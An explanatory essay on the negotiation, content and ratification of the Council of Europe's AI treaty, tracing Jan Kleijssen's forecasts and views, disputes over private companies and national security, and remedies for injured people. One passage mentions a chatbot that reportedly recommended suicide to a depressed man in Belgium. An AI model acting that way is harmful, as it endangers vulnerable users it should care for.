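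The talks started slowly, mainly because of the European Union. The EU had no vote in the CAI, but its 27 members made up more than half of the voting states. It was also still writing its own AI Act, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. According to Hoxtell, who bases this on interviews, Commission officials therefore deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave them a formal mandate in November 2022. Kleijssen mentioned no such difficulty at EuroDIG, where he called the EU's work complementary to the Council's, but an official in his position could hardly have complained about the Commission in public.

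In early 2023 the CAI published a draft of the convention so that outsiders could see what the governments were discussing. Negotiations began in earnest only that spring, a year after the CAI's first meeting.

### How good were his forecasts?

Kleijssen's predictions were fairly accurate, considering the delay. In 2021 he told Justice Trends that he hoped the ministers would decide to start formal negotiations that year, and that a treaty could be "on the table" within two and a half years. The ministers approved the new committee in 2021. The CAI finalised the text in March 2024, at most about eight months later than he had predicted, depending on when in 2021 he gave the interview.

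In June 2022 he gave EuroDIG a firmer date of November 2023, the deadline in the CAI's mandate for producing the text. He called this very fast for a treaty, since negotiations at the United Nations can take ten years or more. The delegates missed the deadline by four months, but finished just within the "less than two years" he had mentioned to Tech For Good. Both time limits came from the governments, so they reflect the member states' ambition more than his skill at forecasting.

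The slow start also left the delegates only about a year for most of the real bargaining. Kleijssen retired in February 2023, just before that bargaining began, and had no official part in the hardest negotiations over how far the treaty would cover private companies and national security.

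## What has Kleijssen said since retiring, and how does the final treaty compare?

After retiring, Kleijssen became an independent consultant. He could still follow the treaty talks through ALLAI, but with much less access than before. Hoxtell reports that only governments belonged to the drafting group. Its papers were classified, and outside organisations had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive.

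In the Hans Franken Lecture at Leiden University on 30 June 2023, Kleijssen said that he and Catelijne Muller were representing ALLAI in the treaty negotiations. He could not share details of the draft, but it was already public that governments disagreed on whether the treaty should cover AI used by private companies or only AI used by public authorities. Kleijssen called it essential that governments uphold the treaty's minimum safeguards "for all uses of AI". He said that leaving companies out would be like making state nuclear plants follow safety rules while exempting private ones.

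The comparison with nuclear plants works well for the harm itself, since a person turned down for a job by a biased system loses as much at a bank as at a ministry. It works less well for the burden of regulation, because nuclear plants are few and dangerous, whereas almost any company can use AI, often for something harmless. A treaty can address this by requiring less of states where the risk is low, as the final text does.

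### The open letters on extreme risk

Kleijssen also discussed that spring's open letters about extreme risks from AI, telling the audience not to lose sleep over a future catastrophe, "at least not yet". He called the appeals for a pause in AI development "disingenuous" because they fuelled hype and drew attention to the leading companies' products. He argued that a six-month pause would be hard to verify and would probably help those companies at the expense of smaller ones. He wanted the companies to deal with existing harms instead. His examples included the Dutch benefits scandal, disinformation about vaccines, and the suicide of a depressed young man in Belgium after a chatbot had recommended it.

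He did worry about the longer term. Drawing on an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he asked what would happen to a society if AI alone created its laws, political narratives and literature. He found this gradual change frightening, and more realistic than the sudden end of civilisation in science-fiction films.

In his criticism, he treated two documents as one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter to ask AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a pause. Kleijssen named Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as signers, but Musk signed the letter and Altman signed the statement.

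His suspicion is fair of Musk, who was starting an AI company that year. It is much less convincing for academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed both documents and were not selling chatbots. Russell later endorsed the Council of Europe's treaty, and Harari himself signed the pause letter. The point about smaller companies is also weak, because a pause on systems above GPT-4 would have held back the few companies able to build them and given the others time to catch up. Kleijssen's objection about verification is stronger, because the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to check one.

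The signers' best reply is that rules take a long time to make. The Council of Europe took five years to get from the Helsinki conference to an adopted treaty, so governments that wait until an extreme risk is obvious may well act too late. AI has also advanced a lot since the lecture. Kleijssen joked in Leiden that ChatGPT had told him his host, Hans Franken, had died in 2011. By late 2026 the strongest models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This progress doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but it makes "not yet", a judgement about 2023, harder to defend.

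Kleijssen also responded to the letters' call for regulation by saying that European policymakers had started on it years earlier. But the final treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, largely leaves out the training of new models, which was the subject of the pause letter. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would usually cover training a new model. Civil society groups had wanted the treaty to cover early research, according to Hoxtell, but governments feared that this would stifle innovation.

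### The fight over private companies

The United States made clear from the start that it would accept binding rules only for government AI, including AI that companies run on a government's behalf. Hoxtell explains that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration had little authority to promise anything about private companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

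The European Commission wanted the treaty to apply to companies unless a state opted out. This would have changed little for the EU, since its own AI Act was going to bind companies anyway. For the same reason, the EU could compromise without losing much. Many of its governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a looser treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few.

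The companies put up little resistance. Their representatives realised early on that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and far fewer attended after the July 2023 draft came out.

Civil society groups were much more worried. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, they warned that the convention "risks giving companies a free pass" and asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) approved the draft unanimously on 18 April, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

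Under Article 3, a state must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must formally declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

Article 3 requires a state to do something about private companies, but the treaty sets no clear minimum for what that must be. GPPi (2026), the think tank where Hoxtell works, calls this arrangement an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls it an opt-out. Neither label fits well. An opt-in would let a state ignore companies, which Article 3 does not allow, and an opt-out would apply the main chapters to companies unless a state objected, which is not the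 default under Article 3.

This leaves room for different approaches, as the declarations so far show. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed three in October 2026. Norway will apply the main chapters to private companies, as Kleijssen had wanted. The EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any.

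### National security

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, while the EU wanted it left out. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials argued that a government that disrespects human rights, such as China's, should not be able to join while keeping its security services outside the rules. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. This account depends on a handful of interviews, so the American motives are less certain than the result.

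The EU's position prevailed. No state has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty excludes national defence completely. The defence exclusion was predictable, because the Council of Europe does not deal with defence. The security exemption is more troubling, because governments have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a security interest.

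Civil society groups won a condition that exempted activities must respect international law, including human rights. States already had this obligation, but the wording makes it harder for a government to treat the exemption as permission to ignore older treaties. Someone under unlawful surveillance could still bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Taken literally, Kleijssen's demand for safeguards on "all uses of AI" would cover intelligence services too. But he made it while talking about private companies, and he did not discuss a security exemption in the lecture.

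### What states have to do

In Leiden, Kleijssen said he expected the treaty to contain general principles, a human-rights impact assessment, national supervisory authorities and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new AI systems. Most of this is in the final text, though often in softer language.

Risk assessment is one of the stronger parts of the treaty. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Hoxtell counts the duty to assess these impacts as a gain for civil society. In November 2024 the CAI published HUDERIA, a method for such assessments. GPPi expects it to make practice more consistent across countries.

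Article 26 is also fairly firm. Each state must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and money to do the job. Article 13 only encourages states to set up sandboxes. The final principles leave out sustainability, which Kleijssen had also expected, and the treaty mentions the environment only in passing. He had complained in the lecture that a tiny improvement in a model could use as much energy as burning a forest.

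The treaty bans no use of AI, not even the social scoring and mass biometric surveillance that CAHAI had singled out. Under Article 16, each state must assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that sees no problem with a practice therefore doesn't have to ban it.

Governments will also review one another's work through a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. Responding to the lecture, Franken said that the European Court of Human Rights would have "ultimate control". The final text gives the court no such role, although Hoxtell notes that its judges could consult the report explaining the treaty.

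ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* complained that governments had "blatantly ignored" calls for equal treatment of companies, no blanket exemptions, and firm rights instead of vague principles. That criticism is harsh, given what civil society gained on risk assessment and international law, but it lost on all three of these central demands.

### Could an injured person use the treaty?

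Kleijssen complained that nobody could rely on an ethics code in court. Suppose a benefits agency's AI system wrongly flags a woman as a likely fraudster in a country where the treaty is in force. Article 14 requires the state to ensure that relevant information about the system is documented and, "where appropriate and applicable", shared with her. This information must be enough for her to contest a decision that officials based substantially on the system's output, and she must be able to complain to a competent authority. If the system significantly affects her rights, Article 15 also entitles her to effective procedural safeguards.

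This closes the gap CAHAI found in the updated Convention 108, because the new rules still apply when an official approves the computer's answer. The Dutch parents who struggled to get an explanation from the tax authority would have had a stronger claim to one. But no article gives people the right to appeal to a human being, which Kleijssen had asked for. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is also weak, since states need only "seek to ensure" it.

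The woman could not bring a case in Strasbourg under this treaty. She probably couldn't rely on it directly in most national courts either, because nearly every article tells states to "adopt or maintain measures", which is too general for a judge to apply easily to one person's case. Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do, and only if they are consistent with its legal system. In its explanatory notes, the Council of Europe describes the treaty as a common framework for applying legal obligations that states already have. Her case would therefore rest on national law, and the treaty would help mainly by obliging her government to have adequate law.

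A man wrongly rejected by a private employer's software would have less certain protection. Norway has promised to apply the main chapters to companies, so once the treaty binds it, it would owe him much the same safeguards as the woman. In Ukraine, he would depend on whatever measures the government chose. In an EU country, he could use the AI Act, data-protection law and the rules against discrimination at work, which all exist without the treaty. The treaty itself would not give him a claim against the employer in any country, because it binds only states and the EU.

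### Kleijssen on the adopted text

No detailed verdict from Kleijssen on the final treaty has turned up. He was due to speak at a webinar on 26 March 2025, AI Laws' *The Council of Europe’s AI Convention* (2025), whose programme included the treaty's effectiveness and remaining challenges, but no recording or transcript has turned up either.

The abstract of his 2025 talk at Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, is positive but very general. It credits the Council with "setting binding legal standards on a global level" and does not discuss the compromises on companies or national security. That description was also premature for the AI treaty, which nobody had ratified by the end of 2025.

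### Is the treaty in force?

The treaty was still not in force at the start of December 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. They were the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel.

Only two of the signatories had ratified the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe treaty office's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The office's list for November shows no further ratifications up to late that month.

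Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, all of them Council of Europe members, but its ratification counts only once and not as a member state's. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, including at least two from member states. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if all three came in December 2026, the earliest date would be April 2027. That would not be unusually slow, since the Budapest Convention took more than two and a half years to enter into force.

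Which countries ratify matters more. Negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep American support. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, but has not ratified, and the Trump administration has since rescinded the Biden executive order on AI that matched the American position in the talks. Britain, Canada and Japan, which had supported that position, have also signed but not ratified, so the treaty does not yet bind any of the four governments.
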